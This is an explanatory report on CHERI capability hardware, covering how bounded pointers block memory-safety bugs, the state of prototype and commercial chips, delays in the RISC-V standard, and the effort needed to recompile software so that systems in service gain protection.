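# How long capability hardware would take to protect systems already in use

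## What is capability protection, and why does it need new hardware?

Capability hardware is a processor that checks every memory access against limits stored in the pointer being used. A pointer is a value that holds the location of data in memory. On capability hardware, it also records which memory the program may access through it and what the program may do there, while on an ordinary processor it holds only the location. The most developed design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International started in 2010. CHERI is a set of additions to existing processor families, including Arm and RISC-V.

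Capability protection is meant to make existing software safer without rewriting it. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024), in *CHERI*, put the world's open-source C and C++ code alone at over 12 billion lines, and nobody is going to rewrite all of that in a safer language soon. CHERI requires only a modified chip and the same software recompiled with modest edits. A server or pump controller already in service has neither, so how quickly people replace equipment matters as much as how good the design is.

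### Memory-safety bugs

A memory-safety bug is a programming error that lets software read or write memory it should not. C and C++ are prone to these bugs because they let a program calculate an address and use it, and leave the programmer to make sure the address is correct.

Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user name and then copies in a 20-byte name without checking its length. On an ordinary processor, the first 16 bytes fill the buffer and the last four overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The processor allows this because the program may legitimately use that address for other purposes. If the extra bytes land on another variable, they change its value. If they land on a return address, which records where the program should continue when the current function ends, an attacker who chose those bytes gains some control over what runs next. *CHERI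 under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) describes both outcomes and names the Morris Worm of 1988 as one of the first widely recognised exploits of a buffer overflow.

On a CHERI processor, the pointer to the buffer carries the buffer's start and end. A byte-by-byte copy stores sixteen bytes as before. The seventeenth store falls outside the bounds, so the processor blocks it and raises an exception, leaving the neighbouring data unchanged. By default, the operating system then stops the program.

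A teaching program, the University of Cambridge's *Exercise an inter-stack-object buffer overflow*, reproduces this with a single stray byte. It places two 16-byte buffers side by side, writes the letter "a" at the start of the upper one, and then writes "b" one byte past the end of the lower one. According to the University of Cambridge's *Answers*, the ordinary version prints "a" and then "b", because the stray write has changed the upper buffer. The CHERI version prints "a" and then stops with a bounds fault. In both versions, the function that does the writing has four instructions, with no comparison or branch. The store instruction itself checks the bounds, so the check adds little overhead but needs a chip that supports it.

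Besides overflows, which are errors of place, programs also make errors of time. These are mainly uses after free, in which a program gives back a block of memory, keeps an old pointer to it, and uses that pointer after the block has been reassigned. CHERI deals with these errors on the heap, the region from which programs request memory as they run. The system quarantines freed blocks, sweeps memory for old pointers to them, cancels those pointers, and only then reuses the space.

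The UK government's *CHERI technology for cyber security* cites Google and Microsoft research for the usual figure, that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs. The share varies with the code. Schreyer reports that it fell from 76% to 24% on Android over six years, an example of what memory-safe languages can do. Schreyer also reports Google's estimate that memory-safety bugs make up about 75% of the flaws that attackers across the industry exploited before a fix existed.

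### What a capability contains

A capability is a pointer that carries bounds, permissions and a validity tag, all of which the processor checks. On a 64-bit machine it takes up 128 bits, plus one bit for the tag. Half of the 128 bits hold the address, and the rest hold the lower and upper bounds, the permissions (whether the program may read, write or execute there) and a field that can seal the capability. A program can pass a sealed capability around but cannot use or alter it.

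Two full bounds would need 64 bits each, which would make a capability four times the size of a pointer. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) explains how the design reduces this to twice the size. A pointer nearly always lies inside or close to the object it refers to, so the address and the two bounds share most of their leading digits, and the capability doesn't have to store those digits three times. Small objects such as the 16-byte buffer still get exact bounds, but the bounds of large objects are rounded outward, and the software that allocates memory must add padding so that they never reach the next object. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), which reports benchmarks on Arm's CHERI prototype Morello, concludes that doubling the size of pointers halves the cache capacity for workloads made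 up largely of pointers.

Bounds would be useless if an attacker could write new ones, so two rules prevent this. A valid capability can be derived only from another valid capability, through dedicated instructions, and it can never have wider bounds or more permissions than its parent. When the machine starts, the firmware receives capabilities that cover all of memory. These are passed to the boot loader, then the operating system and finally the applications, and each stage can narrow them. According to *PoisonCap* (2026), the processor checks a capability's tag, whether it is sealed, its permissions and its bounds before any access completes.

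The tag enforces the first rule. An attacker who overwrites a capability in memory with 16 bytes of their own choosing can set its address and bounds to anything. But an ordinary write also clears the tag for that slot, so the next attempt to use the forged pointer causes a fault. This works only if ordinary instructions cannot set the tag. *FRESCO* (2026) notes that CHERI stores the tag separately from the data for this reason.

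### Why a software update cannot add it

The tag must stay with the capability in every part of the hardware that stores or moves it. In *About CHERI*, Moore (2025) shows that every 64-bit general-purpose register gains 64 bits of metadata and a one-bit tag, as does the program counter, the register that tracks which instruction comes next. The caches, and the network that keeps them consistent between processor cores, must move each tag together with its data.

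Main memory is harder to adapt, because conventional memory chips have nowhere to store a tag. Watson, Moore and colleagues describe a controller that keeps all the tags in a reserved table and attaches them to the data on its way to the processor. A one-bit tag for every 128 bits takes up 0.8% of memory, consistent with their figure of under 1%. Designers can instead use spare bits from the memory's error correction, and small microcontrollers can hold the tags in on-chip memory. The instruction set also needs new instructions for creating and narrowing capabilities, and its loads, stores and jumps have to enforce those capabilities.

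An update can change which instructions a chip runs, but it cannot widen the registers or rewire the caches, so a chip made without capability hardware will never have it. Developers can check bounds in software, and they do so during testing with tools such as AddressSanitizer. *Redesigning Hardware to Support Security* (Farrow, 2022) reports that on a suite of 291 test programs, CHERI had better coverage than AddressSanitizer, used less memory and ran faster. A software checker also keeps its records in ordinary memory, where a stray write can corrupt them.

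Old programs compiled for plain 64-bit addresses can run on the new chip, but they keep using plain addresses and so gain no protection. Memory protection requires pure-capability code, which is compiled so that every pointer is a capability. In hybrid code, only marked pointers are capabilities, and the *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) says that such code provides little or no protection.

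### What it does not stop

CHERI checks whether a program may access a given piece of memory, so it doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. It also doesn't stop a program from following a badly designed rule, such as accepting a command to open a valve from anyone who sends it. Farrow lists parsing and logic errors among the problems that remain.

CHERI also leaves gaps within memory safety, and the 2024 overview by Watson, Chisnall and colleagues lists three. CHERI does not stop a program from reading memory it never initialised, though compilers and memory allocators have other remedies for that. It does not catch every confusion between types of data. Its quarantine method does not cover the stack, the region that holds a function's local variables, where stale pointers are a real problem in C++. By default, CHERI also misses overflows inside a single object. In the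 University of Cambridge's *Answers* to another exercise, a write past the end of an array changes the field next to it on the CHERI machine just as on the ordinary one, because the bounds cover the whole 132-byte structure. A compiler option tightens the bounds but requires more changes to the source code. The design's threat model excludes physical tampering with the chip.

Microsoft's security team reviewed the company's critical vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that CHERI, including its protection against use after free, would reliably have stopped over two-thirds of the memory-safety ones. If memory-safety bugs make up 70% of all vulnerabilities, CHERI would stop roughly half of the total. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that the "up to 70%" in *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's Department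 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a ceiling.

When the hardware traps an overflow, the attacker does not gain control of the program, but by default the program crashes. Software can avoid the crash if someone has written code to handle the trap. In one University of Cambridge exercise, the operating system kernel catches the trap and returns an error, and the program keeps running. Most existing software has no such handler, so an attacker who knows of an overflow in a protected device may still be able to crash it, and to do so again after each restart. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a vulnerability counts as mitigated if exploiting it is certain to crash the program. It mostly should for a web server, but if the program controls a boiler's pressure, stopping it may itself cause an accident. The UK government's page puts the direct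 losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed machines without any attacker, at $5.4 billion.

### From a standard to a protected system

Between the idea and a protected machine lie seven steps, most of them in different hands.

1. A standards body or processor company fixes the architecture: the new instructions and the format of a capability, so that chips and compilers agree.
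2. A design firm builds a processor core that follows it. Many such firms license their cores to others and never make a chip.
3. A chip company combines the core with memory controllers and other circuits, and a factory produces it.
4. An equipment maker designs the chip into a product, such as a server, a phone or an industrial controller.
5. A customer buys the product, usually when an older one is due for replacement.
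6. Software suppliers rebuild the operating system, libraries and applications as pure-capability code.
7. The operator runs that rebuilt software in daily service, with the protection switched on.

The CHERI Alliance (2026), the non-profit that promotes the technology, describes much the same sequence, from research and processor designs through chips, modules and products to users, with software, tools and regulation alongside. Its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that most activity is still evaluation, prototypes and early pilots.

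If any step fails, the customer gets no protection, and the people at each step have reason to wait for the others. DSIT describes a deadlock in which hardware makers will not produce a chip that has no software, because it would have no market, and software developers will not write for a chip that does not exist. It also says buyers are largely unaware of the risk, so they ask for neither.

The installed base is all the devices of one kind in service at a given time, such as every working server or every programmable controller in water treatment. Service life (T) is the number of years a device stays in use, which can be much longer than the period over which accountants write it off or the vendor supports it. Lead time (L) is the number of years from today until the first capability-equipped products of that kind ship. The ramp (R) is the number of years from that first shipment until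 nearly all new units have capability hardware. The protected share is the result that matters, and it is the fraction of the installed base that has both capability hardware and software rebuilt to use it.

These delays add up because each begins when the one before it ends. For example, if the lead time were three years, the ramp five and the service life ten (all invented numbers), manufacturers would sell the last ordinary units in year eight, and those units would stay in service until year eighteen. A faster chip design programme would shorten only the three-year lead time. Software is a partial exception, since developers can rebuild it on prototypes before the hardware is ready, and it lengthens the total only if it finishes last. The following sections cover the delays in order, beginning with the chips.

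## How close is capability hardware to products that can be bought?

As of December 2026, the closest thing to a capability chip on the market is ICENI, a microcontroller from the British start-up SCI Semiconductor. A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip that runs devices such as thermostats and pumps. SCI has made a first batch and taken orders, but it does not appear to have announced volume production. Arm, Intel, AMD, Apple and the RISC-V companies do not appear to have announced a commercial CHERI processor for phones or servers. The lead time (L) is therefore perhaps one or two years for the simplest devices and probably at least five for phones and servers.

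### The first chips

For years after CHERI's start in 2010, researchers ran it only in simulators and on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA is good for trying out a processor design but too slow and expensive for most products. In January 2019, the UK government announced Digital Security by Design, a programme that funded a purpose-built chip. Arm used the funding to build Morello, a prototype board with a CHERI version of an existing Arm processor. Arm shipped the first boards in January 2022, so the prototype took about three years even with public money and a processor to start from.

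Arm made Morello for research and never put it on general sale. DSIT gives a price of around $10,000 per board and reports that more than 100 Arm engineers worked on Morello. By early 2024 the Digital Catapult, a UK innovation agency, had distributed nearly 40 boards, mostly to small companies. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, had sent out around 30 more, some of them to multinationals such as Boeing, Siemens and Rolls-Royce. Smaller firms found the board complex to work with, and the funding on offer was too small to interest large ones. But receiving a board did lead one supplier, the European RISC-V processor designer Codasip, to take up CHERI.

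DSIT thought in 2024 that a commercial version of Morello would probably need significant market demand to pay for its development. Arm does not appear to have announced one since.

Microsoft led the design of CHERIoT, a small version of CHERI for RISC-V microcontrollers, which offers a cheaper route to capability hardware. The project released version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025. According to CHERIoT (2025), the instruction set had not changed since December 2024, so a chip company could build to it without worrying that it would change. Two processor designs follow the specification. CHERIoT Ibex has a three-stage pipeline and starts one instruction at a time, while CHERIoT Kudu has six stages and can start two. Together they cover roughly the same range as Arm's microcontroller designs. These processors are far too small to run the versions of Linux and Android used on servers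 and phones.

### What SCI planned and what it has made

ICENI uses the Ibex design. In a 2025 presentation, Ferris and Povey, in *Project Sunburst*, set out the steps that would take it from a design to a product:

1. An FPGA board called Sonata, ready in October 2024, let customers start writing software before any chip existed.
2. A test chip would follow on a 22-nanometre process from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Design & Reuse's *lowRISC and SCI Semiconductor Partner to Create First CHERIoT Commercial Tapeout* describes this as a multi-project wafer, meaning that several customers share one wafer and its cost, and each gets a few samples.
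3. SCI would then make its initial silicon, with fixes that make the chip easier to test and manufacture.
4. Volume production would come last, at a target speed of 300 MHz, with a second generation to follow.

The public dates for these steps have slipped. eeNews Europe's *First CHERI RISC-V embedded chip and Early Access Programme* (2024) said the chip would be available in 2025. In April 2025, lowRISC (2025), a Cambridge non-profit that develops open-source chip designs and was SCI's partner in the project, also said ICENI would reach "first commercial availability this year". In November 2025, the first chips were still on their way back from the factory, and SCI planned to scale up to mass production in 2026.

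The chips had arrived by March 2026. A post by one of SCI's co-founders on the CHERIoT site showed one working on a development board at up to 250 MHz, a sixth below the target. The chip has the full set of CHERIoT protections, including protection against use-after-free errors.

SCI's progress since then is harder to establish. The CHERI Alliance, in *ICENI*, describes the chip as a real microcontroller that runs CHERIoT systems in production hardware. But the alliance's interim findings, which Finney (2026) presented in April in *CHERI Adoption Programme*, list it as "ICENI prototype". By September SCI had more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). The same article reports that the company had fabricated its first devices, that demand had exceeded its manufacturing capacity, and that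 it was raising £5 million to increase production. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) gives the same figure for orders. In November, Hackett (2026) still wrote in *SCI Semiconductor* that the company "is developing" its ICENI range.

SCI is probably still preparing for volume production, since a company that had begun would normally say so, particularly while raising money to pay for it. In that case, the first chips came a few months late, and mass production is most of a year behind the plan of November 2025. Such delays are not unusual for a new company's first chip. But SCI, founded in 2022, needed about four years to get a first batch of the simplest kind of capability chip, even though it had Microsoft's processor design to build on.

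The orders are also small, at £2 million (about $2.7 million). DSIT puts worldwide chip sales for industrial electronics in 2022 at $74 billion, nearly 28,000 times as much. SCI has 35 staff and plans to hire 15 more within a year, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *英國安全晶片新創獲五百萬英鎊注資 強化AI時代資安防護* (2026). These orders show that some customers want the chip, but they are much too small to affect the ramp (R).

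### The RISC-V standard is late

SCI could go ahead because CHERIoT has its own specification. Companies that want to put CHERI into RISC-V processors large enough to run Linux are waiting for a final specification from RISC-V International, the body that maintains the RISC-V architecture. If a company builds a chip to a draft and the final version differs, the chip may not run software compiled for the final version.

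Internal review of RISC-V International's CHERI specification started on 11 December 2024. The organisation's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled the freeze for 15 June 2025, public review from the next day, and the board's final approval for 28 August 2025. The CHERI Alliance's *Towards a reference QEMU for CHERI platform emulation* (2026) records that draft 0.9.3 was in circulation in January 2026. The specification was still a draft, numbered 0.9.8.2, in May 2026, at least eight months after the planned approval. The plan allowed 74 days between freeze and approval, so even a freeze in May 2026 would have moved ratification to the second half of the summer. It is unclear whether RISC-V International has ratified the specification since.

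Missing tools explain little of the delay. When the working group wrote the plan, it already had a compiler, an emulator and a formal model of the instruction set, but it did not yet have the test suites or the conventions that let separately compiled pieces of code call each other.

The size of the change may explain more, because CHERI affects so much of the processor that several of RISC-V International's other groups have a say in it. The architecture also had too few free instruction codes to give every load and store a separate capability version. The specification therefore adds a mode bit to the program counter, which determines whether the same instruction code uses a plain address or a capability. This affects every part of the processor that decodes instructions.

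The delay probably matters less for the next two years than for the five after that. Codasip has designed its processors without waiting for the final text, but a large chip company planning a product it will sell and support for a decade has more reason to wait.

### What onsemi bought from Codasip

In October 2023, Codasip announced what it called the industry's first commercial implementation of CHERI for RISC-V (RISC-V International, *Codasip announces first commercial implementation of CHERI memory protection*, 2023). The product was a processor core for other companies to license and build into their own chips. SemiWiki reported that lead customers would get early access in the second half of 2024. Codasip has since added a development kit called Prime, which runs the core on an FPGA. No chip containing the core appears to be on sale.

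The American chipmaker onsemi paid $14.5 million for part of Codasip, a price that became public in October 2026. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip's low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) reports that the transfer covered 27 of about 260 employees and a licence to Studio, Codasip's processor design tool. The sale did not include the CHERI cores. In an interview for the CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*, Codasip's chief executive, Ron Black, said that the product line it sold has no CHERI support. Codasip can still use those small processors in its own chips, and Black said that it would add CHERI to them.

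Accounts differ on what Codasip will now sell. XPU.pub's *Codasip Pivots Away from RISC-V IP* reports that the company has left the licensing business to sell chips. In its own April 2026 announcement, carried by Design & Reuse, Codasip promises more CHERI processors for licence, as well as finished chips and FPGAs. The announcement is better evidence of the company's intentions, and it fits Black's statement to the CHERI Alliance that customers in defence and critical infrastructure had asked for physical products.

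The sale is mildly good news for the supply of CHERI hardware. Codasip now puts nearly all its effort into CHERI, and most of that into mid-range and high-performance processors that execute instructions out of order. Phone and server processors also work this way, so Codasip is aiming at the part of the market where CHERI has no products.

But Codasip's board had been looking for a buyer, and Jon Peddie Research infers that a sale of the whole business fell through. Making chips costs much more than licensing designs, and Black gave no date for the first chip. Also, onsemi bought the processors without CHERI, although it sells to carmakers and industrial firms, two of the sectors where the case for CHERI should be strongest.

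### Servers and phones

The broadest survey of the field is the CHERI Alliance's assessment for the first quarter of 2026. Finney, in *Introducing the CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026*, says it draws on public sources, technical developments and contact with the organisations involved. Its main finding on hardware is that hardware is maturing more slowly than software. The Alliance reports that most organisations still depend on FPGAs, prototype chips, development boards or early microcontroller designs, and that limited production silicon is among the most significant barriers. Other barriers include incomplete standards, gaps in certification, a shortage of skills and limited commercial demand.

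The alliance exists to promote CHERI and the UK government funded the study, so both had reason to present progress favorably. That makes the finding on hardware more believable.

Finney's interim results list silicon, "inc. Linux capable silicon", among the top five blockers, which suggests that no server or phone processor is close to release. The same results mention that other, unnamed vendors have silicon in design, and the alliance names Apple, Google and Microsoft among the organisations contributing to CHERI. A contribution can be research or software and need not lead to a chip. However, Apple in particular rarely discusses a processor before it goes on sale, so one of these companies could be further along than outsiders know.

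The missing products (smartphones, personal computers, and servers and storage) accounted for about half of chip sales in 2022, or $271 billion of $534 billion, according to DSIT's figures.

### Who moves first?

Part of the reason is the deadlock between chip makers and software developers that DSIT described. Digital Security by Design aimed to break it by paying for hardware that had no market. This largely worked for software. RISC-V International's plan mentions a version of the FreeBSD operating system with over 10,000 packages that make full use of CHERI. Testing that much software would have been harder without Morello.

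The delay is now mainly commercial. Chip makers want orders before they commit to a product. Equipment makers can't order a chip that doesn't exist, and few of them have seen CHERI working in a product like theirs, so Finney also lists the lack of use-case examples as a blocker. Black expects application software to come only once the chips and the basic software are complete. A company deciding on a product needs a price, a delivery date and some assurance that the chip will still be available in ten years, and a prototype board doesn't provide these.

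DSIT found that CHERI needs no significant changes to manufacturing processes, equipment or materials, so a chip factory can make a CHERI design as readily as any other. The expense is in the design work, which DSIT's study puts at 200 to 300 engineer-years for a high-end Arm core. That would take two to three years for a team of 100, about the number that worked on Morello, and six to nine years for SCI's entire staff of 35. This explains why the start-ups began with microcontrollers, and why a phone or server processor depends on a company the size of Arm.

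Arm could afford the work, but DSIT's account of the phone market suggests that its customers would not pay for the result, at least not yet. Phone chips are crowded and finely tuned for low power, and each new generation takes a long and expensive design phase. CHERI would have to compete for space on the chip with features that phone buyers ask for. Google and Apple would also have to do a great deal of work to adapt their operating systems and apps. Arm already offers a cheaper feature, the Memory Tagging Extension, which catches many but not all memory-safety bugs, and a phone maker that wants better security can choose that first.

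Simple embedded devices are in a better position in nearly every respect. Their processors cost less to design, open-source designs are available to start from, and a new product may have no old code to adapt. The security case can also be stronger. DSIT gives the example of industrial process control, where a device that needs fewer patches over a long life may repay the extra cost of the chip. The same argument applies in telecoms, but operators own a lot of expensive equipment and want a return on it before they replace it. Carmakers have many layers of suppliers and must follow safety rules that differ from country to country.

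A company that makes both the chip and the product could escape the deadlock, because it would not need to persuade anyone else to go first. DSIT makes this argument for firms such as Samsung and Intel, which design and manufacture their own chips. The argument applies at least as well to Apple, which designs its processors and controls the operating system that runs on them. DSIT cautions that the divisions of a large company can fail to coordinate in much the same way as separate firms.

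### The 2024 lead times

In DSIT's study, the consultancy RSM also estimated how long CHERI would take to reach different kinds of product, using market data, interviews and a survey. RSM searched business databases and found 394 firms with premises in the UK that might use or supply CHERI. It interviewed representatives of 18 companies, at least six of them outside the existing CHERI community, and received 22 valid survey replies. DSIT, the National Cyber Security Centre and the programme's advisory group had promoted the survey, so the replies came disproportionately from people who already knew of the technology.

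Market data can show how large a sector is but not how long it will take to adopt a new processor, so the lead times are best read as the informed opinion of a small group. They are still the most specific estimates available.

The dates they imply depend on the starting point. The table shows dates counted from May 2024, when the study was published, and from December 2026, for a manufacturer that commits to CHERI now.

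| Kind of product | Lead time in the study | Counted from May 2024 | Counted from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple consumer devices | 2 to 3 years | 2026 to 2027 | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| Phones | 5 to 6 years | 2029 to 2030 | End of 2031 to end of 2032 |
| Telecoms and defence | At least 5 years | 2029 or later | End of 2031 or later |
| Cars | 5 to 8 years | 2029 to 2032 | End of 2031 to end of 2034 |

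Only the estimate for simple consumer devices can be checked so far, and it looks slightly optimistic. By May 2026, the earlier end of its range, there was a first batch of ICENI chips but no consumer product. To meet the later end, May 2027, SCI would have to reach volume production and a customer would have to ship a finished device. A small run is possible, but a mass-market product in five months is unlikely because SCI's schedule has already slipped.

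The study's predictions about which sectors would adopt the hardware first have been more accurate. It named embedded systems as the most likely first adopter, and the first chip offered for sale is a microcontroller. It also rated phones as unlikely to adopt the hardware in the near term, and two and a half years later no phone chip has appeared. No phone maker is known to have started, so the last column of the table is the safer guide for phones.

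The forecast is most open to challenge in defence, which Black expects to be the first commercial adopter, ahead of critical infrastructure. SCI's figures are at least consistent with that, since its government contracts are worth nearly four times its orders, though some of that money may pay for development rather than chips. The forecast and Black's view could both be right, because a defence ministry can be the first to sign a contract and still take more than five years to design the chip into a radio or a vehicle, certify it and put it into service. Telecoms has a similar gap between interest and products. The CHERI Alliance names Ericsson as a contributor, but no CHERI network equipment is on sale.

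The study gives no lead time for servers. Phones are the closest substitute, since both need a high-end core and a very large body of software. Some cloud companies now design their own server chips, which removes one step, and they have a more direct interest in security than phone buyers do. But most of them license the core from Arm, so they would still need Arm to build a CHERI version first. Five years is therefore a reasonable minimum for servers too, which would put the first ones at about the end of 2031.

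## What software must be recompiled before a new chip protects anything?

If the first CHERI server goes on sale at the end of 2031 and a customer copies programs to it from an old machine, most of them should run. But they will still use plain addresses, so attackers will be able to exploit nearly all the same memory-safety bugs until someone recompiles the programs and much of what they depend on.

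### Why old programs gain so little

*CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) explains that a CHERI chip checks an old program's memory accesses against a single default capability for the whole program. A 20-byte name written to a 16-byte buffer stays within that capability's bounds, so it still overwrites the neighbouring data. The operating system can narrow the default capability to confine the program to part of memory, but this adds little on a server or phone, where the processor already keeps programs out of each other's memory.

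Developers who recompile can choose between hybrid code, in which only marked pointers are capabilities, and pure-capability code, in which every pointer is. Hybrid code still works with old libraries, and Anderson (2026) describes it as mostly a way to connect old and new software. In pure-capability code, the compiler also converts pointers the programmer never sees, such as the one that tracks the top of the stack.

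Only pure-capability code gives full memory protection, but its longer pointers prevent it from exchanging data with ordinary libraries in the usual way. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* notes that developers must recompile every library the program links to. If even one library can't be rebuilt, they must replace it, move it into a separate process or leave the whole program unprotected.

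### From the firmware up

Not every layer has to be converted to pure-capability code at once. Arm's version of Linux for Morello runs pure-capability programs on a hybrid kernel. That is already a large gain for a web server, because the server program and its libraries handle most of the data that strangers send.

**Firmware** starts the machine. Customers can rarely rebuild it themselves, so they depend on the equipment maker to do it. *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* (Randal, Almatary and colleagues) lists early CHERI versions of the boot software that embedded RISC-V devices use, but no work on UEFI, the standard firmware interface on servers and desktop computers.

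**The kernel** must at least preserve capabilities when it switches between programs and accept them when a program requests a service. A hybrid kernel does this, but its own memory-safety bugs remain. A pure-capability kernel is itself protected, which matters because an attacker who controls the kernel controls the machine. Edge reports an analysis in which memory safety or compartmentalisation (dividing software into isolated parts) could have mitigated 87% of high-severity Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2022. Recompiling alone would achieve less, because compartmentalisation also requires redesigning the software.

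**Drivers** usually run inside the kernel, so developers have to rebuild them with it. In UK defence trials on Morello, some drivers in CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, crashed the whole kernel because the hardware caught bugs that FreeBSD had always contained.

**Libraries and applications** are mostly easy to adapt, except for those that manage memory or generate machine code themselves. A Python or Ruby script needs no changes, but its interpreter does. Web browsers and Java systems are harder still because they compile code while they run, so developers must modify them to produce capability instructions.

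### How much code has to change

*Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Watson, Laurie and Richardson, 2021) gives the best-known porting figure. In this pilot study, which predates Morello boards, the researchers compiled about 6 million lines of C and C++, including the KDE desktop and its underlying libraries, and ran the result in an emulator. The port took three staff-months and required changes to 1,584 lines. The researchers were CHERI specialists, and they acknowledged that they had done only limited testing of the running software.

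Later ports by other people needed similarly small changes. Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, gives the figures for one library from the defence trials, and *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (2026) gives them for the standard Ruby interpreter. The table's figures for databases include both inserted and deleted lines, so a replaced line counts twice.

| Software | Lines of code | Lines changed | Share | Result |
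|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE desktop and libraries | About 6 million | 1,584 | 0.026% | Ran in an emulator, with limited testing |
| Library from the defence trials | 216,650 | 39 | 0.018% | Built, along with its examples |
| Ruby interpreter | About 600,000 | 464 | 0.077% | Passed 86% of its largest test suite |
| Redis (database) | 281,000 | 173 | 0.06% | Ran its benchmark |
| SQLite (database) | 404,000 | 38 | 0.01% | Ran its benchmark |
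| LevelDB (database) | 93,000 | 21 | 0.02% | Ran its benchmark |

Jenkinson (2024) estimates that the world's open-source code includes about 10 billion lines of C and 3 billion of C++. At the desktop study's pace of 2 million lines per staff-month, porting all of it would take about 540 person-years. That is roughly the effort of designing two high-end processor cores, by DSIT's estimate, and nobody needs all 13 billion lines ported. Porting all of it would actually take longer, because the desktop code was unusually easy to port and the study did little testing, but the editing is clearly feasible.

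Lower layers of software need more changes. In *Assessing the Viability*, Watson and colleagues cite changes of 1.4% for an earlier port of the FreeBSD kernel. The figure was that high partly because it was a hybrid port, in which developers had to mark each capability by hand. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) found average changes of 2.31% in memory allocators, the libraries that hand out memory to programs. Shaw's *CHERI Linux* (2025) reported that the Linux kernel port changed 4,133 files, adding about 115,000 lines and removing about 17,000.

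By April 2024, CheriBSD's small community had produced roughly 10,000 pure-capability packages. Watson, Moore and Fuchs (2024), in *CHERITech’24*, put the protected code at nearly 100 million lines. CheriBSD also offered about 20,000 packages in ordinary Arm form, including the Chromium browser and the OpenJDK version of Java, which nobody had yet adapted.

The 10,000 figure counts packages that compile, and some of those may not work. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* found that most of the allocators in CheriBSD's package collection compiled without changes but crashed on the simplest examples. Allocators are a hard case, so ordinary packages probably fail much less often, but only testing would confirm that.

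### What the line counts leave out

In the defence trials, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory paid 15 teams from industry and academia to port software of their own choice to Morello over up to 12 months. Their projects included drone flight controls, a smart camera, vehicle monitoring and a web stack. Faily analysed the teams' final reports and found six kinds of obstacle:

- missing or unstable dependencies
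- scarce knowledge of CHERI
- missing development tools
- reduced performance
- an unstable platform
- old assumptions in the code

Most teams got something working, but many had to reduce the agreed scope because of the obstacles they met. One team could not install a Python package because the numerical libraries it depended on did not exist for CheriBSD. Another team's build tool could not determine from the 128-bit pointers whether the machine was 32-bit or 64-bit. A third team had to make its application's logic independent of the operating system, get the software working on Linux and then move it to CheriBSD. Faily concludes that the number of changed lines doesn't reflect the time taken, because finding the right lines can be slow.

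*Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, by Lindsay and Shaw of Codasip, replies that Morello was a research platform and that newer processors, tools and operating systems have fixed many of these problems. Codasip sells CHERI processors, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the point about Morello is fair. Several obstacles came from the choice of operating system and would shrink if teams could stay on Linux.

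Dependencies also caused trouble in the 2026 database study, which tried to port six database systems to CHERI on Morello and got four working fully. DuckDB ran only simple queries. MySQL failed because it relies on OpenSSL, an encryption library, and the study found no pure-capability version of it. This was probably a gap in the study's set-up, since CheriBSD has rebuilt versions of web servers and databases that normally use OpenSSL, but one missing library was still enough to stop a program of 4 million lines. All six systems ran with Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which leaves pointers the same size and so lets programs keep their old libraries.

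An operator who installs a new chip and successfully rebuilt software may still lack some of the protection that CHERI can provide. Faily found that the default compiler settings favour compatibility over security, and that the teams mostly checked whether their software still worked and did little testing of whether it had become safer.

Slowdowns could also delay the switch. On Morello, CHERI slowed LevelDB running in memory by an average of 53% and Redis by 5%, and it made no measurable difference to SQLite. Commercial chips should do better, because Morello was a hurried prototype. Lindsay and Shaw report an average overhead of 3.8% in recent benchmarks, but that figure comes from a vendor. If a heavily loaded service slows down noticeably, its operator can keep running the old version on the new chip.

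### Linux in 2026

Most servers and many embedded devices run Linux, so its progress matters more than CheriBSD's. The kernel has advanced quickly. Codasip got version 6.16 running in pure-capability mode in August 2025. According to *Linux*, a status page from The Capable Hub, a British non-profit that works on CHERI software, the code was at version 6.18 by late January 2026. It is still a separate copy of Linux under active development, and some old programs do not yet run on it.

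The software above the kernel is less complete. In September 2025 it was still fairly simple and lacked glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The Capable Hub's *Our Recent Work and Next Steps* (2026) describes a team growing to eight engineers, who were updating the compiler and debugger and adding the PostgreSQL database. Servers also need support for virtual machines, for network features that run small programs inside the kernel, and for the Go language, which developers need to build the common container tools. Randal and colleagues list all three as missing or unfinished.

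Linux also lags on protection against use after free. CheriBSD can sweep memory for pointers to freed memory, but Randal and colleagues class this as research for Linux and say nobody has studied its feasibility there. Software rebuilt for Linux today would therefore stop buffer overflows but leave many use-after-free bugs exploitable. Sweeping needs support in the kernel and allocator, so developers may be able to add it later without rebuilding every application.

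Developers must recompile programs they built for earlier CHERI versions, because the standard RISC-V instructions are not backwards compatible with those versions, Anderson notes. *Portable CHERI OS APIs* (Metzger and Davis, 2026) reports that CHERI Linux and CheriBSD also report capability faults to programs differently. Code that handles these faults on one system may therefore need changes for the other.

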